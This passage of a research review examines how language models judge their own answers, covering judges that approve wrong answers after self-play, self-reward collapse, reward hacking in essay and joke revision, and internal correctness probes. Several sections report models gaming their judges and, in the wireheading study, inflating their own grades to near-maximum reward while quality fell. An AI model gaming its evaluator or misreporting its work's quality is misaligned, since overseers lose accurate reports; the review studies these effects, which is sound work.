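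The training changed which wrong answers the model gave. On a 128-question subset, the model gave about as many wrong answers after training as before, but an untrained copy of the judge approved 89% of them, up from 65%. The newly approved answers tended to be shorter and neatly laid out, with wrong arithmetic. The training did not improve accuracy, and it made the judge less useful for catching mistakes. Before training, the judge approved correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards only 6 points more often.

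Judges that had no part in the training were also more likely to approve the new wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three approving | 44% | 55% |

Zhou describes this as a blind spot that the judges share. The rise across model families supports that, but shared errors explain little of the 55% of wrong answers that the three-judge panel approved. If the judges made their mistakes independently, all three would still approve 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or 47%, of the wrong answers. Overlap between their errors adds about 8 points. Each judge approves most wrong answers on its own, so a panel of stricter judges could do much better. Using the panel's unanimous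 approval as the training reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%.

The effect doesn't always occur. Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two, approval didn't rise.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the writer's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

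approval = at + (1 − a)f,

and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t).

The approval of wrong answers widens the gap, and the rejection of correct ones narrows it. Since f can't exceed 1 and the subtracted term can't be negative,

gap ≤ 1 − a.

For the single programs in the coding audit, a is 0.30, t is 0.88 and f is 0.445. The formula gives 0.70 × 0.445 − 0.30 × 0.12, or about 28 points, which agrees with the measured 27.5.

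The bound holds for any judge, because it only restates that approval can't exceed 100%. It limits how far approval can exceed accuracy, and whether selection or training reaches that limit is an empirical question. In Zhou's experiments, training came close to it when accuracy was low.

| Writer and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers approved after training |
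|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic problems, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic problems, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic problems, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not given |

The effect nearly vanished on tasks the model found easy, mainly because there were few wrong answers to approve. With reasoning allowed, the judge still approved more than half of the wrong answers after training. A small gap between approval and accuracy on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the judge is good, and the same judge could fail badly on harder questions.

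Without reasoning, nearly four in five approved answers were wrong after training, compared with roughly one in ten with reasoning.

The writer's failure rate is what matters, and a benchmark's reputation for difficulty predicts it poorly. Qwen3-4B with ordinary reasoning answered 63.7% of the harder MATH problems correctly, and the gap before any training was 8.6 points out of a possible 36.3.

### Making the judge commit to an answer

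Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain. After self-play, the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and counted an approval only if that answer matched the writer's. On the same 128 questions, the judge approved only 1.2% of wrong answers, though it could see the writer's answer throughout. Hiding the writer's answer worked about as well, and the judge still approved 97% of correct answers.

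A judge that works independently approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false approvals therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is its accuracy at solving the problems. With s at 93%, the limit is 7%. The judge that Zhou merely told to solve the problem was ten times over this limit, so it can't have been solving independently and then comparing. The answer in front of it must have affected its verdict.

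A model judge can identify a student's key error and still give too many marks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes such cases in its comparison of model judges with expert graders on students' mathematics.

Extra computation may explain part of the improvement. In the repeat with Gemma as the writer, the judge that solved each problem first could use 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, while the ordinary judge had 256. Giving both judges the same allowance would separate the benefit of solving the problem first from the benefit of longer reasoning.

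The remedy also depends on a judge that can do the task. Zhou had the judge work out its own solution before judging the pools of 16 programs. The gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong and comparing programs with them was misleading. A 14-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 22.5 points, about the same as the 8-billion one. Programs are also harder to compare than numbers, since two correct programs can look completely different.

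### Is solving the problem again a form of evaluation?

On the arithmetic problems, a judge that commits to its own answer first does little more than check whether the writer's answer matches. A program using this judge could return the judge's answers instead, which would raise accuracy from 20% to about 93%. A judge that approves only answers that match its own exactly cannot recognize a good answer it would not have found itself.

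The method also fails if the writer and judge make the same mistakes. A judge that solves the counting problem the way the writer does will commit to the wrong answer, 47, half the time and to the correct answer, 41, only 37.5% of the time, so it will approve the wrong answer more often than the right one. Committing first then works like majority voting and has the same weakness. Zhou's judge avoided this because it could reason and the writer couldn't, so the two rarely made the same mistake.

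Working out an answer first can still be part of real evaluation. A human examiner often does this, then reads the student's solution closely where the two differ, and sometimes finds that the examiner's own answer was wrong. A model might do the same if the rules let it change its answer after comparing. One could test this by taking only the problems where the judge's own first answer is wrong and measuring how often it still approves a correct solution. A high rate would mean that the judge can recognize correct solutions to problems it can't solve itself.

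### Self-approval that helps before it harms

A model can become more accurate by training on its own approval, even on the kind of problem where Zhou found flat accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write out its solutions to GSM8K questions, then rewarded it according to the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. Some of this rapid gain may come from the model learning to lay out and finish a solution, but the reward clearly pushed the model toward correct answers.

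When training continued much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problems. This is harmful selection, and it began after the same reward had been useful for a long time. Averaging the approval of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the fall in accuracy.

Showing the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training questions kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the drop. Such a small share may be enough partly because the reward is a logarithm. Once the judge approves nearly everything, the rewards for different answers to a question are almost equal, so the model learns little from them. On the few questions where the judge has the correct answer, a wrong solution still scores far below a right one.

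A model can also be rewarded for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for those that reached the most common answer. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on unseen competition problems as it did after training on true answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the full reward because its answers to each problem matched.

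They found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One was to hold back 1% of the problems with known answers and stop when accuracy on them peaked. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model instead of the model being trained. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. Freezing the original model's votes works because the model being trained can't change them by changing its own answers. However, a frozen judge that reads the answers can still have weaknesses to exploit. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy peak and then decline with two of the frozen judges they tried.

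In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Majority-vote training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, 22 ended with the answer the model already favored, whether or not it was right. This training mostly makes a model more confident in the answers it already favors, so it helps where higher confidence means an answer is more likely to be correct.

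Ding (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* to explain why more problems make collapse more likely. In the model, each answer depends partly on something specific to the problem and partly on something shared, such as a general leaning toward some number. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so it settles on its own answer more slowly as N grows. The shared part is trained on every problem at once, so drift toward a common answer grows just as fast however many problems there are. Above a critical N, this drift outpaces the settling and the answers collapse. The critical N is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared part. In a small transformer, removing the shared part prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

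Whether self-derived rewards help at all also depends on what the model already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models could learn from these rewards in mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered well. A small Llama model could do so only after training on written-out reasoning.

### When the model sets its own grade

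In the training described so far, the model had to write something the judge would approve. In a simpler arrangement, the model writes its own grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when that grade is also the reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is for.

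Two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, were trained on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the first condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward, so a model that learned to always give itself the top grade would earn the maximum reward whatever it wrote.

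On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B did learn this. Its reward reached about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the outside reward. This gap suggests that the training was harmful. The quality score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so 0.05 doesn't mean that 95% of the summaries were bad.

Self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and the reward added the rest. On sentiment, where right and wrong are clearer, the excess was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward. Mistral-7B maintained 75% accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

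This is a different failure from a search that finds outputs its judge overrates. The training corrupted the judge, and the summaries didn't need to be convincing. A search at test time can't corrupt the judge, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But a model trained in this way would be a poor judge in any later search.

### Essays and jokes

Many tasks have no answer key, so human opinion has to serve as the hidden check. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's approval and the quality of the work diverged in this setting, without any training. The study started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, the same model scored each essay, gave advice and then rewrote it. Three human raters separately scored each version using the same written criteria.

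With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which soon levelled off and then fell in the last round. Most of the extra revision was therefore useless, and the last round was probably harmful. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores rose steadily. With GPT-4, the model's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. Alternatively, the judge may score an essay higher because it has just seen the author follow its advice. In either case, the text alone didn't fool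 the model, whereas the wrong answers in Zhou's study also fooled judges that had never seen them before. Having a fresh copy do the scoring is a simple precaution in a revision loop.

In an informal 2025 experiment, Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning to write jokes that GPT-4.1 rated highly. The ratings rose steadily to 9 out of 10, but the jokes drifted toward absurd, vaguely profound stories that the experimenters didn't find funny. This suggests that selecting for high ratings didn't make the jokes funnier. It can't show whether they got worse, because the only check was the taste of a few people, who didn't score jokes from before and after training. The judge was also a different model from the writer. The wording of the prompt mattered here too. One reader got a rating of 6 out of 10 for a joke from another model, then a 3 after telling the judge that it would see good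 and bad jokes and should be honest. A second reader tried something similar and still got a 7.

Having the judge reason before scoring may not solve this problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained on a reasoning judge's scores learned to produce adversarial outputs that stronger judges also rated highly.

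### Is any of this deliberate?

None of these studies shows deliberate gaming, in which a model studies its judge in order to fool it. The coding test used best-of-N, in which nothing steers the writing toward the judge's weaknesses. Training reinforces whatever earned approval, even if the model has no information that a judge exists. A model can end up answering every problem with the same number without planning to, because each small accidental step toward agreement earned reward.

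The essay experiment comes closest to showing an author strategically exploiting its judge, because the author read the judge's scores and advice before each revision and could have written to raise its score. But the fresh copy of GPT-3.5 didn't overrate the essays, which suggests that the inflated scores came from the judge's context rather than the author's strategy.

To establish deliberate gaming, researchers would have to show that a model's outputs depend on what it believes about its judge. They could give a model the same programming task twice, saying once that a program will run its code and once that another model will only read it. A model trying to write correct code has little reason to treat these differently. If its code failed hidden tests more often when it was told the code would only be read, but looked no less convincing, that would be a sign of gaming. The case would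 be stronger if the model's written reasoning also discussed the judge's weaknesses.

Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward. A model that understood its situation could predict that a high grade would influence whether people trust or deploy it. Separating grades from rewards reduced inflation in Africa and Ting's experiments, but would not remove that incentive.

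## How far one judge reaches: different tasks, and signals inside the model

A model that can pick out its own correct proofs might have a single skill of telling good answers from bad ones, or many separate skills, each learned from a particular kind of training text, such as marked homework or code reviews. Most experiments so far can't distinguish these possibilities because they used mathematics, programs and small puzzles. A single skill should help about as much in other subjects of similar difficulty, and one internal signal of correctness should work in all of them. If the skills are separate, the model should judge well only in areas where its training text included examples of judging.

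### One family of models on trivia and Sudoku

In 2024, Song and colleagues made an early comparison between tasks using base models, which have learned only to predict text. The tasks were 3,610 trivia questions and 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question or puzzle and judged each answer once, and a program kept the answers the model judged good. The table shows the resulting generation-verification gap.

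| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's Sudoku accuracy, to 25.8%. It barely improved the model's trivia accuracy, even though far more of the trivia answers were correct before filtering.

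The smaller models' failure on Sudoku is odd, because checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. Even a poor judge would have helped. If the 7-billion-parameter model had approved 90% of its correct grids and 30% of its wrong ones, 6% of the approved grids would have been correct instead of 2%. A gap of about zero means it approved wrong grids about as readily as correct ones. Yet most of the models could improve their answers to GSM8K word problems by judging them. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on plenty of graded mathematics and very little Sudoku checking. If so, the skill is limited to familiar material. Stambler's later results were similarly uneven, with large gains on puzzles and hardly any on the held-out forms.

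A model's judgment of the same answers also depends on how it is asked. Song and colleagues compared a bare probability of "Correct", a written verdict and a written score, and found only weak correlations between them. When an answer had to pass all three checks, the 72-billion-parameter model's gap was 3.7 points, against 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone. The prompts may draw on different knowledge, but combining checks would also help if the model had one opinion of each answer and reported it with random noise. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the model has one judge or several.

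### Why facts are harder to check

A check helps when it uses information the model didn't use when writing the answer. In Sudoku, a model may guess a digit early and never return to it, while a check can go through every row. When a model names the wrong author of a novel, a check can usually draw only on the same memory that produced the answer.

This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a model's P(True) predicts whether its trivia answers are correct. The results probably differ because Kadavath and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, while Song and colleagues measured selection among answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and an obscure one 10% of the time, and it gives every answer to the easy question a probability of 0.8 and every answer to the obscure one 0.2. Keeping only answers above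 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, because it drops the obscure question. But the probabilities can't help choose among answers to the same question, because those answers all get the same probability. A model's self-evaluation can therefore predict which questions it will tend to answer correctly without identifying the correct answer among several attempts at one question, which is what best-of-N requires.

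Models can nevertheless recognize facts they can't recall. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten phrasings of each. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. Later training on unrelated facts destroyed recall much faster than recognition. When the researchers replaced an answer in the training text, the models gave the new answer if asked but still confirmed the old one. Learning a new fact evidently doesn't teach a model to reject the one it replaces.

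Commercial models showed similar patterns. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. At these rates, if it judged one of each, it would accept only the correct score in about 70% of cases and only the altered one in about 2%.

If those rates held for the model's own answers, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. They almost certainly wouldn't, because a researcher picked the wrong scores in the test, and a model's own wrong guesses are harder for it to reject. Filtering also can't help when the correct score never appears among the samples. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N, so we don't know how much current models would gain from it.

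Near misses were harder for models to reject. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the Billboard chart in a given week, models accepted songs that held that place in neighbouring weeks more often than random songs from the top ten. More reasoning hardly changed overall accuracy at producing or checking facts, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. For mathematics, longer reasoning by the judge was one of the more reliable improvements, so extra compute seems to help judging mainly where there is something to work out.

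### Thirty-seven models on nine tasks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison. It tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each judge reasoned in writing before calling an answer correct or incorrect.

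Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The first share is the ceiling for a pass-or-fail judge, and the second is the model's ordinary accuracy. For example, if half of a model's answers are correct and the judge approves 90% of those, the gain is 25 points when the judge also approves 30% of the wrong answers, but about 6 points when it approves 70% of them. In trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

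Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic than on common sense and specialist knowledge, which agrees with Song and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to a Sudoku or logic puzzle breaks a rule stated in the prompt, and the judge can point to the broken rule. The usual explanation comes from complexity theory. As some puzzles grow, solving them takes exponentially more work, as far as anyone knows, while the work of checking a solution grows much more slowly. That difference probably matters less here because the puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had only 12 blanks, and the logic problems had at most eight true-or-false variables, or 256 possible answers.

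Matrix multiplication fits this explanation. Checking helped less when the task was to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers. A model that checks the product in the ordinary way repeats the whole calculation, with the same chances of making a mistake. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and comparing the results is a shortcut, although Lu and colleagues say there is none, but at this size it only cuts the multiplications from 64 to 48.

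### Checking one's own answers and checking another model's

In the same experiment, models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers by checking them. They were also more likely to approve wrong answers when those answers came from themselves or from other models in their family.

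One reason may be that the stronger models had already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which did gain something from a separate check. If a model corrects errors while solving a problem, the errors left in its finished answers are mainly ones its own checking missed, and a second check by the same model is likely to miss them again. The evidence is thin, since it rests on four families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Still, it suggests that a small gain from a separate check needn't mean poor judgment, because the first answer may already include part of the benefit.

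A judge also approved more of another model's wrong answers the more closely that model's solutions resembled its own, as measured by a program that compares the meaning of texts. This held within and across model families, and it fits Zhou's finding that judges' errors overlap.

The advantage of judging other families is probably smaller than it looks. Each judge's figure for other families is an average over many solvers, and most of those are weaker than a strong judge. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as the solver improves, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. A strong model therefore has a harder task when it judges its own answers than when it judges other models' answers. A fairer test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the judge. When Buvanesh and colleagues did that with two judges of similar ability, the outside judge repeated about two-thirds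 of the errors the model made when judging its own work.

### Puzzles with more and more people

A judge might also work on easy problems but fail on harder ones of the same kind. Knights and Knaves puzzles are a convenient way to test this. Every person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, while checking an answer only requires comparing it with each statement.

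Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had Gemma 3 models solve such puzzles, judge each of their own solutions several times, and train on the solutions they approved most of the time. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with the true answers in place of the model's verdicts. The figures are for the 4-billion-parameter model. Rows with self-judged training show the best result among several approval thresholds, so those results are slightly inflated.

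| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3 people | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| True answers on 2–3 people | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3 people, then own verdicts on 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Own verdicts on 2–3 people, then true answers on 4–5 | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |

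In the first round, the model's own verdicts added 9.7 points and the true answers added 15.6, so self-evaluation gave about 60% of the benefit of true answers. What the model learned also carried over to puzzles larger than any it had trained on. In the second round, its own verdicts added 4.1 points and the true answers added 12.6, so self-evaluation gave about a third of the benefit.

The judge's drop on larger puzzles seems to come from asking the same judge twice rather than from the size of the puzzles. When Qi and colleagues ran a second round on the small puzzles, the model's own verdicts added 2.6 points and true answers added 12.5, an even smaller share of the gain from true answers than on the larger puzzles. The model had already learned most of what its judgments contained during the first round, while the true answers still held new information.

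Song and colleagues saw the same thing on GSM8K, where the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training, at about the same speed for models of every size. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a simple equation. It assumes that training improves both ordinary and selected answers at rates that depend on the gap between them, with ordinary answers improving faster. The gap then shrinks by a constant proportion each round. If each round closes 70% of the gap, less than 3% is left after three rounds. The curves fit well, but the paper measures quality by the model's confidence in its answers, which can keep rising even when the answers are wrong.

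How much a model gains from judging its own work also depends on its size. Training the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on its own verdicts raised accuracy from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, compared with 12.5% using true answers. The 12-billion-parameter model criticized and revised its solutions, then trained on pairs in which it had rejected the first version and approved the second. It reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% using true answers. Within one kind of puzzle, a model's own judgment can therefore be nearly as useful for training as true answers.

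Training on a mix of subjects helped much less. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about 20,000 mixed questions, including some that asked for proofs or scientific explanations with no easily checked answer. Accuracy on Knights and Knaves rose by 2.2 points, compared with 9.7 after one round of training on the puzzles themselves. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on a set of harder mathematics problems and did not improve on GSM8K. Without answers to the training questions, the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge had failed to distinguish sound explanations from plausible ones or the questions were poor practice for these tests.

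### Work without an answer key

For essays, charts and research plans, a model has to decide what counts as good as well as whether the work meets that standard. It may also favor its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this with summaries of news articles. Models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from those of people and other models, and they rated their own higher than human readers did. The better models were trained to recognize their own writing, the more they preferred it. This suggests that familiarity is a cause, since the training didn't improve the summaries.

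Tests of current models on open-ended work measure how well the models do the work but not how well they judge it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round in which six models attempted 11 such tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in that round averaged 65% against the standards the group applies to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

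A model could score low because it can't do better work, or because it wrongly judges its work good enough and stops. To tell which, researchers could have the model compare its work with better human work. If it rates its own higher, they could rewrite the human work in the model's style, without changing the content, and repeat the comparison. If the model then rates the human work higher, that would mean style had skewed its first judgment. If it still rates its own higher, it probably isn't detecting the difference in substance.

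Self-preference distorts a search when the candidates include someone else's work, or when the model decides whether its own work is good enough to hand in. Suppose a model adds two points to the score of anything it wrote. In best-of-8, it wrote all eight candidates, so they all gain two points and the ranking doesn't change. But if the pool included a human draft worth 8, the model's own draft worth 7 would score 9 and win. An inflated score also ends the search too early when the model is deciding whether to stop. Song and colleagues found that the most common score models gave their own answers was 10 out of 10, which leaves little reason to keep searching.

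The bias may also vary among a model's own drafts. If the model scores drafts higher because they are familiar, the most typical draft gains the most, and the search drifts toward ordinary work. That would do little harm in a routine report but a lot in a research plan, where the best idea may be an unusual one.

### Reading expected success from inside the model

The judgments so far all appear in a model's output, but a model may also contain information about whether an answer is right that its output doesn't show. While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. The probe's only input is the hidden state, not the text of the question or answer, so if it succeeds, the hidden state must contain something related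 to correctness.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe on the hidden states of models that reason at length. These models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning to recheck it. The probe accurately predicted whether each intermediate answer was correct, sometimes before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the model once the probe was confident reduced token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. The models had therefore sometimes kept reasoning after their hidden states already indicated a correct answer.

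*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar prediction into the model. At every step, a language model scores all the entries in its vocabulary, including some that are never used. The paper's method, ZIP-RC, trains the scores of these spare entries to form a grid, with the likely quality of the finished answer on one axis and the number of tokens still to come on the other. The model produces this forecast in the same pass as the next token, so the forecast requires no extra model computation.

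Three small models learned to predict whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct, using about 100,000 of those solutions, each marked right or wrong. A penalty on changes to the ordinary token probabilities kept the models writing almost exactly as before. By the end of a solution, Qwen3-1.7B's prediction was right 88% of the time, and it caught 82% of the wrong solutions. Based on the published accuracy scores, always predicting success would have been right about 67% of the time.

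Forecasts made before the first token were much less accurate than those made after the model had solved a problem. Their total variation from the true distribution, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match, was 0.46. Some of that is noise, because the researchers estimated the true distribution from 256 attempts spread over many cells of the grid, but the gap in accuracy is still large.

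One variant helps show how much of this signal was in the model before the training. Manvi and colleagues froze everything except the final layer, which turns hidden states into token scores. Accuracy fell to 71%, barely better than always predicting success, and the forecast caught only 12% of wrong solutions. This does not necessarily contradict the accurate probes of the earlier study, because the two tests differ. The probe only had to judge answers at the points where they appeared, while the frozen model's last layer had to forecast quality and length together at every token. The 12% also depends on the cut-off of 0.5, and a stricter cut-off would have caught more. ZIP-RC is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to forecast its own success with little compute, but weaker evidence that it could do so before the training.

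### What a search gains from the forecast

A forecast of the whole distribution of answer quality shows when another attempt is worthwhile. If the forecast is that every answer will certainly have a quality of 0.6, a second attempt adds nothing. If the quality is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0, one attempt still averages 0.6, but the better of two averages 0.8. ZIP-RC estimates this expected best result, subtracts a penalty for computation and delay, and continues, drops or starts attempts accordingly.

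The table compares methods on Qwen3-1.7B using roughly equal compute. AIME 2024 is a set of hard competition problems, while GSM8K is easy for this model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.1% | 91.2% |
| Vote weighted by trained self-evaluation | 59.4% | 91.6% |
| Drop any attempt whose forecast falls below 0.4 | 43.3% | 89.6% |
| Full ZIP-RC search | 65.8% | 92.2% |

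The third and fourth rows use the same forecast, but the fixed cut-off does worse than a plain vote and the full method does best. A fixed cut-off probably fails on hard problems because every attempt at them looks unpromising, including the one that would have succeeded. The full method compares attempts with each other and with the option of starting again. The value of an internal signal, like that of a written score, therefore depends heavily on the rule that uses it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the first column are less certain than they look.

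The main limitation for judging range is that all the training and test problems were mathematical. The forecast helped on both easy and hard problems, but Manvi and colleagues did not test whether it would recognize a faulty legal argument or a bad plan. A probe can also do well by detecting how hard a problem is, as in the trivia example, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would rule this out.

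### Whether the model uses the signal itself

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Hidden states encode the length of the text so far, its language and how often the model has revised its answer, and some of this information will be related to correctness. If long solutions with many revisions are usually wrong, a probe can predict errors from the number of revisions alone, even if no later computation in the model depends on a judgment of correctness.

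In ZIP-RC, the software removes the spare entries that carry the forecast before it picks the next token, so the forecast can't directly affect what the model writes. Only the outside program acts on it. Without that program, the model would predict its own failure and go on writing the same wrong solution. The combined system searches for answers with high expected success, but that doesn't show that the model searches this way on its own. The token savings in the probing study also suggest that a model can carry a useful signal without acting on it, since the models kept going when their hidden states indicated that they could stop.

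To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained a small model on Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a varying target number. The model wrote its attempts in a regular format and marked each one as a success or a failure. The researchers traced this marking to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognizing that it had reached the target.

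An internal check steers the text here, since the model's decision to stop or try again depends on it. Similar components appear in the model before its training on Countdown and in a general reasoning model from DeepSeek. But the check is simple. The model compares the number it has just reached with a target in the prompt, a task well suited to attention heads that attend to earlier tokens. Judging a proof or a business plan involves no such comparison, so this may be one of many task-specific checks rather than a small example of a general one.

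A stronger test would combine the two approaches across subjects. Researchers could find a signal of correctness in mathematics, then raise or lower it while the model worked on programs, trivia and essays. If lowering the signal made the model abandon good answers in every subject, and raising it made the model accept bad ones, that would be strong evidence that the model uses one shared judge. If the change affected only mathematics, the model would have to be judging other subjects by some other means. The tests of transfer would also need answers matched for difficulty and style, because a general signal that work is going badly could transfer between subjects without distinguishing right answers from convincing wrong ones.

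## What happens to behaviour and risk as test-time compute grows

A model that reasons for longer also judges its own work more often, because it keeps deciding which steps to trust and which to redo. Researchers usually can't log these judgments as scores, but they can observe the resulting behaviour. Experiments have found that more compute can make a model pursue its task more steadily, behave more erratically, or get better at exploiting flaws in the task. The effect depends a lot on whether someone asked the model to reason for longer or it did so unprompted.

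### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that when several models reasoned for longer, they were more often wrong on simple counting questions that contained irrelevant details. For example, a question might say that someone has an apple and an orange, add that a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange, and ask how many fruits the person has (two).

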